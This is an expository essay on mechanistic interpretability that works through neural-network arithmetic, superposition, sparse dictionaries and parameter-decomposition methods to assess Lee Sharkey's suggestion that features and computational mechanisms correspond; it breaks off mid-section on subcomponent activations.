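# Features and computational mechanisms in neural networks: how far the two correspond

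## Activations, weights, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable constants. Developers choose the operations and a training procedure sets the constants, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to recognise a cat or complete a sentence. Researchers try to recover that method from the numbers.

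Interpretability researchers describe what they find in a neural network in terms of features and mechanisms. Features are the properties of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat in a photograph. Mechanisms are the separable pieces of its computation, such as the one that recognises cats. Lee Sharkey, one of these researchers, has suggested that the two are roughly dual, so that having a cat feature and having a cat-recognising computation would be nearly the same fact. Judging that suggestion requires a few basic concepts, most of which can be shown using a layer with two inputs and two outputs.

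### A layer with two neurons

Networks consist of layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ is a grid of numbers (a matrix), $b$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

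For the input $x = (1, 2)$, the top row gives $1 + 4 - 1 = 4$. The bottom row gives $3 - 2 - 4 = -3$, which ReLU turns into 0, so $y = (4, 0)$. For the input $(2, 0)$, the same arithmetic gives $y = (1, 2)$.

The six constants in $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same for both inputs. The numbers in $x$ and $y$ are activations, which exist only while the network processes one input. A neuron is one entry of $y$ together with the row of $W$ and the entry of $b$ used to compute it. This layer has two neurons, A (top) and B (bottom). Neuron A has activation 4 on the first input and 1 on the second.

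The activations of a layer also form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a researcher can measure them along any direction in that space. For example, the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1. The amount of $d$ in $y$ is the dot product $d \cdot y$, which is 2.4 for the first input and 2.2 for the second. These values are close, even though the individual neurons respond quite differently to the two inputs. If the network used $d$ to represent a property that both inputs share, a researcher who inspected neurons one at a time would miss it.

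### Reading, writing and attention

A weight matrix does many things at once, and it helps to have a name for the smallest thing a matrix can do. A rank-one matrix is the product $uv^T$ of two vectors, and multiplying an input by it gives

$$(uv^T)x = (v \cdot x)\,u.$$

The dot product measures how much of $v$ is present in the input, and the output is $u$ multiplied by that amount. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $u = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 2)$, the dot product is 2.2 and the output is $(4.4, -2.2)$. An input at right angles to $v$, such as $(-4, 3)$, produces zero however large it is. Researchers therefore describe a rank-one matrix as reading from $v$ and writing to $u$. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways. One way is to split $W$ by rows, so that neuron A's piece reads from $(1, 2)$ and writes to the top entry of the output. Other ways of splitting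 $W$ ignore the neurons. The proposal to treat certain vectors of weights, called parameter components, as a network's mechanisms builds on this freedom to choose how to split the matrix.

The terms "reading" and "writing" also suit the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back in. Some layers, called MLP layers, work on each token separately. Each neuron in an MLP layer reads from the stream, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to get its activation, and adds that activation times its own fixed vector to the stream.

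Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads working in parallel. For every token a head computes a query and a key, by multiplying the token's vector by matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then writes at token $i$ the vector

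$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

Suppose that at "it", in "The cat hid because it", an attention head gives "cat" a share of 0.9. The head then adds $0.9\,W_O W_V x_j$ to the vector at "it", where $x_j$ is the vector at "cat". Queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, while the values ($W_V x_j$) and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stressed that these two jobs are completely separable. Changing $W_O W_V$ alone would change what the head copies but not which tokens it attends to.

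To test whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing or shrinking it, and observe how the output changes. Setting neuron A to zero on the input $(1, 2)$ changes the layer's output from $(4, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$. Ablating neuron B changes nothing on that input, because its activation is already zero, but it would change the output on $(2, 0)$. The result of an ablation therefore applies only to the inputs tested. Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of $y$ that lies along it. Removing $d$ from $(4, 0)$ leaves $(2.56, -1.92)$, which a ReLU layer could not produce because its outputs are never negative. Later layers would then receive a kind of vector they never received in training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, lists this among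 the known defects of such interventions, which can push a model off its training distribution and elicit unusual behaviour.

### Features joined by weights

The current vocabulary of features and circuits developed in work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims as speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, often to single neurons; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

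The most detailed example from Olah and colleagues is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. These neurons take most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors one layer earlier. A five-by-five grid of weights, one per relative position in the image, connects an early detector to a later one at the same orientation. The strong positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron's activation increases when the earlier one responds to a short segment with the right orientation at any point along that curve. Weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The researchers set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They also said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

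A circuit in this sense is a graph whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are weights. The weight between a direction $a$ in one layer and a direction $c$ in the next is the number $c^T W a$, so the definition applies even when features do not line up with neurons.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, June 2022) compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, where one has the binary code and can watch the memory change as the program runs. The weights correspond to the code, the architecture to the processor that executes it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. A reader can't understand an instruction such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, and the variables get their meaning from how the instructions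 use them. Olah concludes that the reverse engineer must first divide memory into variables that make sense separately, and that finding interpretable features is arguably the field's central task. Once this is done, each weight can be read on its own as a connection between two features.

The comparison implies that the two vocabularies depend on each other, but not that they are the same. It also puts features first, as most of the field did for some years.

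### Neurons with several meanings

Dividing memory into variables is hard because some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several different things. *Zoom In* describes one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

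The leading explanation has been superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed small networks using that room. They trained a network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them:

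$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference between features, which is easy to calculate for the pentagon. Number the corners 1 to 5 in order and give each direction length 1. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then $W^T h$ is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding an offset of −0.31 and applying ReLU reduces feature 1 to 0.69 and sets the rest to zero. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1. $W^T h$ is then 0.19 for each of them, but 0.62 for the inactive feature 2, because it lies between them. After the offset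 and ReLU, only feature 2 is nonzero. Superposition is useful only if such coincidences are rare, which is why the sparsity of features matters so much to the theory.

*Zoom In* gives an example from a real network, InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature appears spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers could in principle distinguish them.

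That example is now in doubt. Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Olah, withdrew the original reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), reporting that no later neuron picks the car back out of the combination. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to a neuron's original function developing offshoots during training, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both for a question about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and for one about a Gospel (John the evangelist). Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to have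 two meanings.

Single neurons may therefore be better variables than the field had assumed, but explanations built from them are long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in one model, which raised its loss, the measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. That number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

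Giving every neuron a single function would not eliminate superposition. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one. The vectors those neurons write to the stream therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another.

### Learned dictionaries

If features lie along directions other than the neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one whose weights stay fixed. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training minimises

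$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises differences between $h$ and its reconstruction. The second is a constant times the sum of the entries of $z$, and it pushes most of those entries to zero. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction, so the tool approximates $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

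A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one place in the network and leaves open how the layer before it produced that vector. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explained why this makes circuits hard to trace through MLP layers: a typical latent combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. Each latent then reads along its row of the encoder, passes through ReLU and writes along its column of the decoder, like a rank-one matrix with a threshold in the middle. The direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one in another layer becomes

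$$z_{\text{early}} \times (\text{decoder column of early} \cdot \text{encoder row of late}).$$

Only the activation $z_{\text{early}}$ depends on the input. The dot product is computed from weights alone and is the same for every input, so the result is close to the circuits of 2020. However, these weights belong to the transcoder, which only approximates part of the original model. Transcoders can also be very wide. Those for Qwen3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

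Sharkey and colleagues review the weaknesses of these dictionaries. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries also tend to show feature splitting, in which a latent for cats is replaced by separate ones for Siamese, Persians and Maine Coons. The latents also depend on the training data. Autoencoders trained on chats have a good latent for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text usually lack.

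The review uses "latent" rather than "feature" for a dictionary entry, because "feature" has come to cover several ideas. It also says that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The meaning of "circuit" has changed too. For most researchers it now means the part of a network that accounts for one chosen task, with attention heads, whole MLP layers or, more recently, latents as its nodes. They find a circuit by intervening on activations, and judge it by how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour and whether it includes unnecessary parts or omits necessary ones. The software presented in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) finds feature circuits that are narrower still, since each explains a single output.

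That shift has made the weights less prominent. In 2020 they were the edges of the graph, and Olah compared them to the program itself. Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionary directions are directions in activation space, so they only interact with a network's mechanisms and are not the mechanisms themselves. They also object that the field has paid little attention to how weights compute the structure it finds in activations.

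## The claim that a cat feature is a cat-recognising computation

If dictionary directions are not a network's mechanisms, the word "feature" needs another definition. Lee Sharkey offered one in June 2025 in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research had developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method for splitting a network's weights into parameter components, each meant to be one mechanism. Near the end of the interview, Sharkey brought up features, which researchers had talked about intuitively for years without managing to define them.

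Sharkey suggested that a feature is something that uses one parameter component. On this view, a model that has a cat feature has, "perhaps equivalently", a computation that recognises cats. Sharkey called this a kind of duality, though by no means an exact one, because some components could not be called features and are more naturally described as steps in the network's algorithm. Sharkey therefore considers components the more general notion.

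Earlier in the interview, Filan was uneasy that APD's test cases were all about representation, such as squeezing several features into a few dimensions and recovering them. Filan said that a network might have mechanisms that do not represent any individual feature, and that it might take five mechanisms to represent a single feature. Sharkey shared the worry, and said that representation and computation are related but not perfect duals, and that which of them to think in is partly a matter of convenience. The group had chosen toy networks in which representations do correspond to mechanisms because they could know the right answer in advance. They had found it harder to train networks with several computational steps and a known answer. APD's success on the toy networks is therefore not evidence that features and mechanisms correspond elsewhere.

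### Three readings

These remarks are compatible with at least three claims of very different strength.

Taken literally, the claim is that the cat feature and the cat-recognising computation are the same thing. This cannot be right if a feature is a property of the input, because the presence of a cat in a photograph is not a computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for the internal state that represents something and for the condition in the world that it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of the representation and the second its content. The computation produces the vehicle, a pattern of activations, when the content, a cat, is in the picture, so it is distinct from both. A more charitable version of the claim is that a network has a cat feature if and only if it has a cat-recognising computation.

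A second claim is that features and mechanisms correspond one to one. Sharkey's phrase about using one parameter component suggests this. The claim would be false if, as Filan considers possible, a mechanism represented nothing or a feature took five mechanisms.

The weakest claim is that researchers can define features in terms of mechanisms, but not the reverse. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced APD, contains only this claim. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed to define a network's features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". In the same passage they wrote that a network's mechanisms are not equivalent to its features, and that parameter components are better thought of as steps in an algorithm than as representations of properties of the input.

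The word "activate" has a special meaning here. A transcoder's latent is active when a number passes a threshold, whereas Braun and colleagues count a parameter component as active when it has a causal influence on what follows. For a mechanism $m$, let

$$N(m) = \{x : \text{ablating } m \text{ changes the network's output on } x\}.$$

A feature is then a property that the inputs in $N(m)$ share and other inputs lack. Each mechanism has one such set, but two mechanisms can have the same set, and a property that a researcher can read off the activations may not correspond to any such set. The definition therefore does not support the idea that features and mechanisms correspond one to one.

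### Older definitions of a feature

Braun and colleagues were responding to three definitions that Elhage and colleagues had discussed in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any of them.

Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. Elhage and colleagues observed that "cat" and "car" seem to be basic units, which form reliably across models, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. Braun and colleagues raised the same objection with the example "cat or car".

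Another option is to restrict features to properties that people can understand, but this leaves out too much. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. Elhage and colleagues wanted that to count as a feature.

The working definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This covers properties that today's networks store only in polysemantic neurons. The paper calls the definition slightly circular, and Braun and colleagues agree, since it defines objects in one network by means of objects in another. They add that it may not fit features with more than one dimension. Some networks, for example, represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle, and a single neuron cannot represent a position on a circle.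 The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can inspect the sufficiently large network. If larger networks behaved like larger dictionaries, and replaced one cat neuron with a neuron for each breed, which properties counted as features would depend on the size of network chosen.

The definition based on mechanisms has not replaced the others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

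### Cats, cars and the colour of the sky

The definition is easiest to apply to "cat". Suppose that part of an image classifier's weights, $m$, recognises cats. Ablating $m$ changes the label of a cat photograph. It makes no difference on a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, because a threshold such as ReLU already sets the output of $m$ to zero. $N(m)$ is therefore the set of cat photographs, and "cat" is a feature under the definition.

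The definition also gives an answer where activations alone do not. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey described a researcher who finds one group of activations for cats standing in one position and another group for cats standing in a different one. For Sharkey, whether the network has two cat variables or one depends on what it computes. If every later step treats the two groups alike, there is only one cat variable, however easily the researcher can tell the groups apart. This departs from the habit of treating whatever a dictionary finds as a feature. The drawback is that nobody can count the features at one layer without knowing what later layers do with them.

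"Cat or car" is a harder case. Suppose a network has separate machinery for cats and for cars, each a rank-one piece of the same weight matrix. A researcher could combine the two into one rank-two component, which the network would need for any photograph containing either. Braun and colleagues look for a description that uses few components on each input and keeps each component simple, meaning low in rank. For a photograph of a cat, both descriptions need one component, but it has rank two in the combined description and rank one in the separate description. The separate description is therefore better, and "cat or car" is not a feature. They make an exception for a network that does have machinery dedicated to "cat or car". A classifier trained to raise an alarm at either might have such machinery in its last layer, after separate detectors for cats and cars, and it would then have all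 three features.

This reasoning fails when the lumped component is no more complex than its parts. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Its row of weights is the sum of a row that detects cat faces and a row that detects car fronts. Both rows have rank one, and so does their sum. A cat photograph therefore requires one rank-one piece under either description, so the two descriptions are equally complex.

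In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) had to deal with such ties when they applied a successor of APD to a small language model. Minimising the number of necessary pieces did not favour dividing a piece that served two circuits, so they added a penalty that is larger for one piece needed on half of all inputs than for two pieces each needed on a quarter. The definition can therefore exclude "cat or car", but only with an added preference for specialised parts, whose strength the researchers choose.

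As a third test, Braun and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that a network uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism might involve many neurons across several layers, but they contend that one vector in the space of all the weights implements it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network relies on the fact, and otherwise researchers could remove the vector without any effect. This is a thought experiment, and the networks they decomposed were toy models with at most 100 input features.

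It is unclear which feature this mechanism defines. "Mentions the sky" is too broad, since a model can continue a story about a balloon rising into the sky without needing the sky's colour. The best description may be "text for which the model needs the fact that the sky is blue". This is a property of the input, so the definition applies, but a researcher has to know the mechanism before stating the property.

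A second model that has learned that the sky is green could need its mechanism on exactly the same texts. The two models would then have the same feature but contradictory mechanisms, because $N(m)$ specifies only when a mechanism matters, not what it does. The definition therefore cannot be used in reverse to identify a mechanism from its feature. The example also counts against the charitable version of the identity, since someone could know that a model has this feature without knowing whether it has learned that the sky is blue or green.

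### The argument for the definition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents the method that followed APD, describes the aim as re-basing the notion of a feature in the language of mechanisms. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A network uses different parts of its weights on different inputs.
2. Researchers can identify those parts without naming any concepts.
3. For each part, there is a class of inputs on which the network needs it.

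So each part picks out a class of inputs, and researchers can define features by these classes without appealing to human concepts or an imaginary larger network.

The first premise is plausible for most networks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways a weight can go unused. It may read from a direction at right angles to the current activations, or it may feed a ReLU neuron that stays at zero. They assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise nobody could divide it into separable parts. Sharkey made a similar point about cars on AXRP. Removing the brakes would change nothing while the driver has no need to brake, which is a reason to regard the brakes and the engine as separate mechanisms.

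Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. The methods need no labels, because they search for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few active on each input. But what they find depends on the inputs that researchers supply. Filan pointed out to Sharkey that a car's steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever anyone drives, so APD might count them as one component. Separating them would require testing the car in a situation that involves only one of them. Sharkey agreed that researchers need to examine all the cases in which mechanisms might operate separately. A network tested on too narrow a set of inputs would therefore seem to have fewer and broader features than it has.

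It is also uncertain whether a network has one correct set of parts. When Filan asked him, Sharkey had not decided whether networks have a true decomposition or whether researchers simply prefer the shortest and simplest explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues note in passing that one would first have to accept, as a matter of philosophy, that such mechanisms exist in networks other than toys. If there is no true decomposition, which features a network has will depend partly on a standard of good explanation. Such a standard would still improve on "properties that people understand", because researchers can state it in advance and apply it to any network, but applying it would not amount to discovering the network's own units.

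The third premise is almost trivial, because once researchers have isolated a part, they can ablate it on many inputs and list those where the output changes. The inputs on the list may have nothing in common that a person could put into words, and someone still has to look at examples to name them, as with the latents of a dictionary. If the network needs the part on every input, the list includes all of them, so the feature doesn't distinguish any input from another.

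All three premises lead from mechanisms to features. None implies that every property a network represents is the class of inputs for some mechanism, and the claim that features and mechanisms correspond one to one needs this as an additional premise.

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) instead concluded from the definition that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that representations "fall out of computations, not the other way round". This goes further than the argument allows, because defining one thing in terms of another does not show that the other is more fundamental. A computation over cats also needs some activation pattern to read, and in Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program, variables and instructions depend on each other.

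### Shai's objection

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, replied to Sharkey's post by rewriting its passage about features. Shai changed "Parameter Decomposition" to "Activation Decomposition", and mechanisms became circuits of linearly decomposed activations. The rest could stay as it was, including the definition of a feature as a property of the input that activates particular mechanisms and the claim that mechanisms are fundamental. Shai wanted to know why decomposing parameters should be so different from decomposing activations, which the field already does, and was not seriously proposing a new paradigm.

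Shai also suspected that loose vocabulary was partly to blame. Researchers who call features the fundamental units of networks often mean representations, or the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and they tacitly assume that a representation counts only if it matters to the mechanism. This assumption is close to what Sharkey later said about cats in different positions, so the two camps may disagree less than it seems from their slogans.

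Sharkey answered that the post had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave within the existing one. The approach keeps most of the ideas behind sparse dictionaries because it is meant to solve the problems with them. Sharkey still thought it differed in important ways and would, for example, probably reduce confusion about words like "feature", "representation" and "circuit".

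Shai is right that the wording "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms" is uninformative until someone specifies what a mechanism is, and that it fits any specification. Sharkey's reply does not answer this objection, because Sharkey names a benefit without explaining why weights would provide it and activations would not.

The nodes in circuits of decomposed activations are directions, which a researcher has to choose first. If those directions are supposed to be features, then defining features through the circuits is circular. The researcher could also have chosen many other sets of directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that feature directions are underdetermined as mechanisms, because they do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

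Decomposing a network's weights is more constrained than decomposing its activations. Braun and colleagues describe a layer that only applies one linear map. A transcoder could describe this layer with more and more latents, each active on fewer inputs. Parameter components must add up to the layer's actual weights, and Braun and colleagues argue that a single component would do this best. Components also stay within the original architecture, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues observe that a transcoder can perform computations the original layer could not.

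Even so, it is not enough for the components to sum to the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless decomposition. It has one component for each training example, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that example by itself, and a last component equal to the difference between the weights and the sum of the others. The components sum exactly to the weights, and each example requires only one of them, but together they are just a lookup table of the training data. Under the definition of a feature, every training example would have its own feature.

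To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the components a network does not need on an input can be removed in any combination, not just all at once. The lookup table fails because leaving in some of the invented components would disturb the output on examples they were not made for. Their decomposition meets this requirement only in part, because a long enough search still finds combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal changes the output drastically. The difference Shai asked about is therefore real, but it comes from these restrictions on what counts as a mechanism. A method that decomposed activations under equally strict conditions could adopt the same definition of a feature.

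## Defining a mechanism from the weights

A feature defined by the mechanism it activates is only as clear as that mechanism, so researchers need a way to find mechanisms without starting from a list of features. One option is to interpret each weight separately. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, calls weights the most natural global components of a network, since each one describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But when neurons are polysemantic, a single weight takes part in several unrelated computations. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often a weight has just one use. They had a language model describe the inputs on which ablating the weight changed the network's predictions, then tested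 the description on new text. In transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, 12 to 31% of the weights had one short description that passed the test. The share was lower in ordinary transformers, so a usable definition of a mechanism has to combine weights into larger units.

### Vectors of weights

A network with a million weights corresponds to a point in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension for each weight. Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in that space partly because training moves the point through it in small steps, and the point's final position encodes everything the network has learned. The space also contains the zero vector, which computes nothing, and a part of the network's algorithm should lie somewhere between that vector and the whole network. A mechanism can span several neurons, attention heads or layers, because a vector of weights can have nonzero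 entries in all of them.

Such a vector can also do more than read one direction and write another. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* (2025), an explainer of these methods, gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. Adding three hours means rotating the hand by 45 degrees, which requires a rank-two matrix. A transcoder would need a separate latent for each time of day.

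Nearly any vector of weights would qualify as a mechanism so far, so Braun and colleagues added three criteria. The components must add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. If each neuron is a component, the components are simple and add up to the network, but many are necessary on a typical input. Treating the whole network as a single component meets the first two criteria, but that component is as complicated as the network. A transcoder can be both sparse and simple, but its weights are not the network's own.

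A reader of the post announcing *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* doubted that components should add up to the weights. If superposition means that the same weights serve several computations, the reader argued, the components should sum to more than the network. The author replied that superposed circuits interfere with one another but still have separate vectors, which sum to the network's weights in the group's theoretical framework. Superposition can give a layer more variables than dimensions, the author added, but a network can't have more circuits than weights. The limit on features, the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer, therefore grows exponentially with the layer's width, while the limit on mechanisms, the number of weights between two equally wide layers, grows only with the square of their width. A network need not have as many mechanisms as features.

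### From APD to SPD

APD represents each component as a set of weights the same size as the network's. For each training input, the researchers first use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a component shrinks, to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. They then run the network using only the sum of the $k$ highest-scoring components as its weights, and adjust those components to bring the output closer to the original. Training also penalises high-rank components and any difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights.

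Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks this way. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gives several reasons for replacing the method. A hundred components take a hundred times as much memory as the network. Researchers have to choose $k$ before they know how many components an input needs. Even on toy networks, the method works only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also an unreliable guide to the effect of removing a component. For example, an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely responds to small changes, even if a large change would redirect it.

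Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{T}.$$

Each subcomponent reads from $v_c$ and writes to $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. A mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers is a cluster of subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs.

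In place of gradients and a fixed $k$, SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on the input $x$. A value of 0 means that a researcher could remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. A value of 1 means that it has to stay at full strength. To test these values, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

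and run the network with $W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{T}$ in place of $W$. With $g_c = 0.3$ and $r_c = 0.5$, the mask is 0.65, and as $r_c$ varies from 0 to 1 the mask varies from 0.3 to 1. The importances are correct if the output stays approximately the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$.

Measuring causal importance directly would take too many runs, so the researchers train small networks to predict it while they train the subcomponents. They draw each $r_c$ at random. If an importance is too low, some draws change the output, and training raises it. A minimality loss pushes the other way:

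$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c} |g^{l}_{c}(x)|^{p}, \qquad p > 0,$$

where $l$ runs over the network's matrices. Without this loss, giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input would be a perfect solution, and a useless one.

None of these formulas contains a concept, label or direction picked in advance, so SPD looks for mechanisms without naming features. The result still depends on the training inputs and on how heavily the researchers weight minimality against accuracy.

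### Why every combination must be removable

The numbers $r_c$ make the test much stricter than removing all the unneeded subcomponents together. The lookup table of Bushnaq and colleagues, which has an invented component for each training example, passes the weaker test perfectly. Suppose a researcher wants to explain the network's behaviour on two examples and keeps the components that either one needs. In a sound decomposition, the output on each example stays the same, because the components needed only for the other make no difference to it. With the lookup table, the output may change, so its explanations of single inputs would never combine into an explanation of the network.

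*Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* describes a smaller case, a layer whose matrix is the $2 \times 2$ identity, which returns every vector unchanged. The matrix has rank two, so a straightforward decomposition needs two subcomponents on most inputs. The explainer's spurious alternative arranges many subcomponents in a circle. With eight unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_8$ at intervals of 22.5 degrees, the subcomponents are $v_k v_k^{T}$. If $x$ points along $v_1$, then $v_1 v_1^{T}$ returns $x$ by itself, so the input seems to need only one subcomponent. The eight subcomponents add up to four times the identity, and adding a filler equal to $-3$ times the identity brings the sum back to the identity.

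Keeping only $v_1 v_1^{T}$ gives the right output for this $x$, and so does keeping everything. But removing only the filler gives $4x$, and removing only the other seven subcomponents gives $x - 3x = -2x$. Random masks produce combinations like these and so penalise the spurious decomposition.

The same rule applies to subcomponents that cancel each other. If one raises an output and another lowers it by the same amount, both count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not.

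Random draws test only typical combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only with random masks could do worse than chance under badly chosen masks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the numbers $r_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible. VPD also treats whatever the subcomponents leave out of a matrix as a leftover component with an importance of 0, so the components always sum exactly to the matrix. The adversary can remove this leftover along with everything else the network supposedly does not need.

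An unlimited adversary would be too strict. Suppose that 1,000 unused circuits in superposition each randomly add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output. Their total is typically about 0.3 in size, but an adversary that removed only the negative ones would leave about $500 \times 0.01 = 5$. Bushnaq and colleagues want to count such circuits as unneeded, so in their main evaluation the adversary must use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch, which makes it hard to exploit noise peculiar to one text. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition should have, so for now the definition of a mechanism includes a threshold that somebody has to choose.

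### Needed, or merely responding

Causal importance is one of two meanings that Bushnaq and colleagues give to "active". The other is the subcomponent activation,

$$a_c = \lVert u_c \rVert\,(v_c \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the vector entering the matrix. It measures how strongly the subcomponent responds, whatever happens later in the network.

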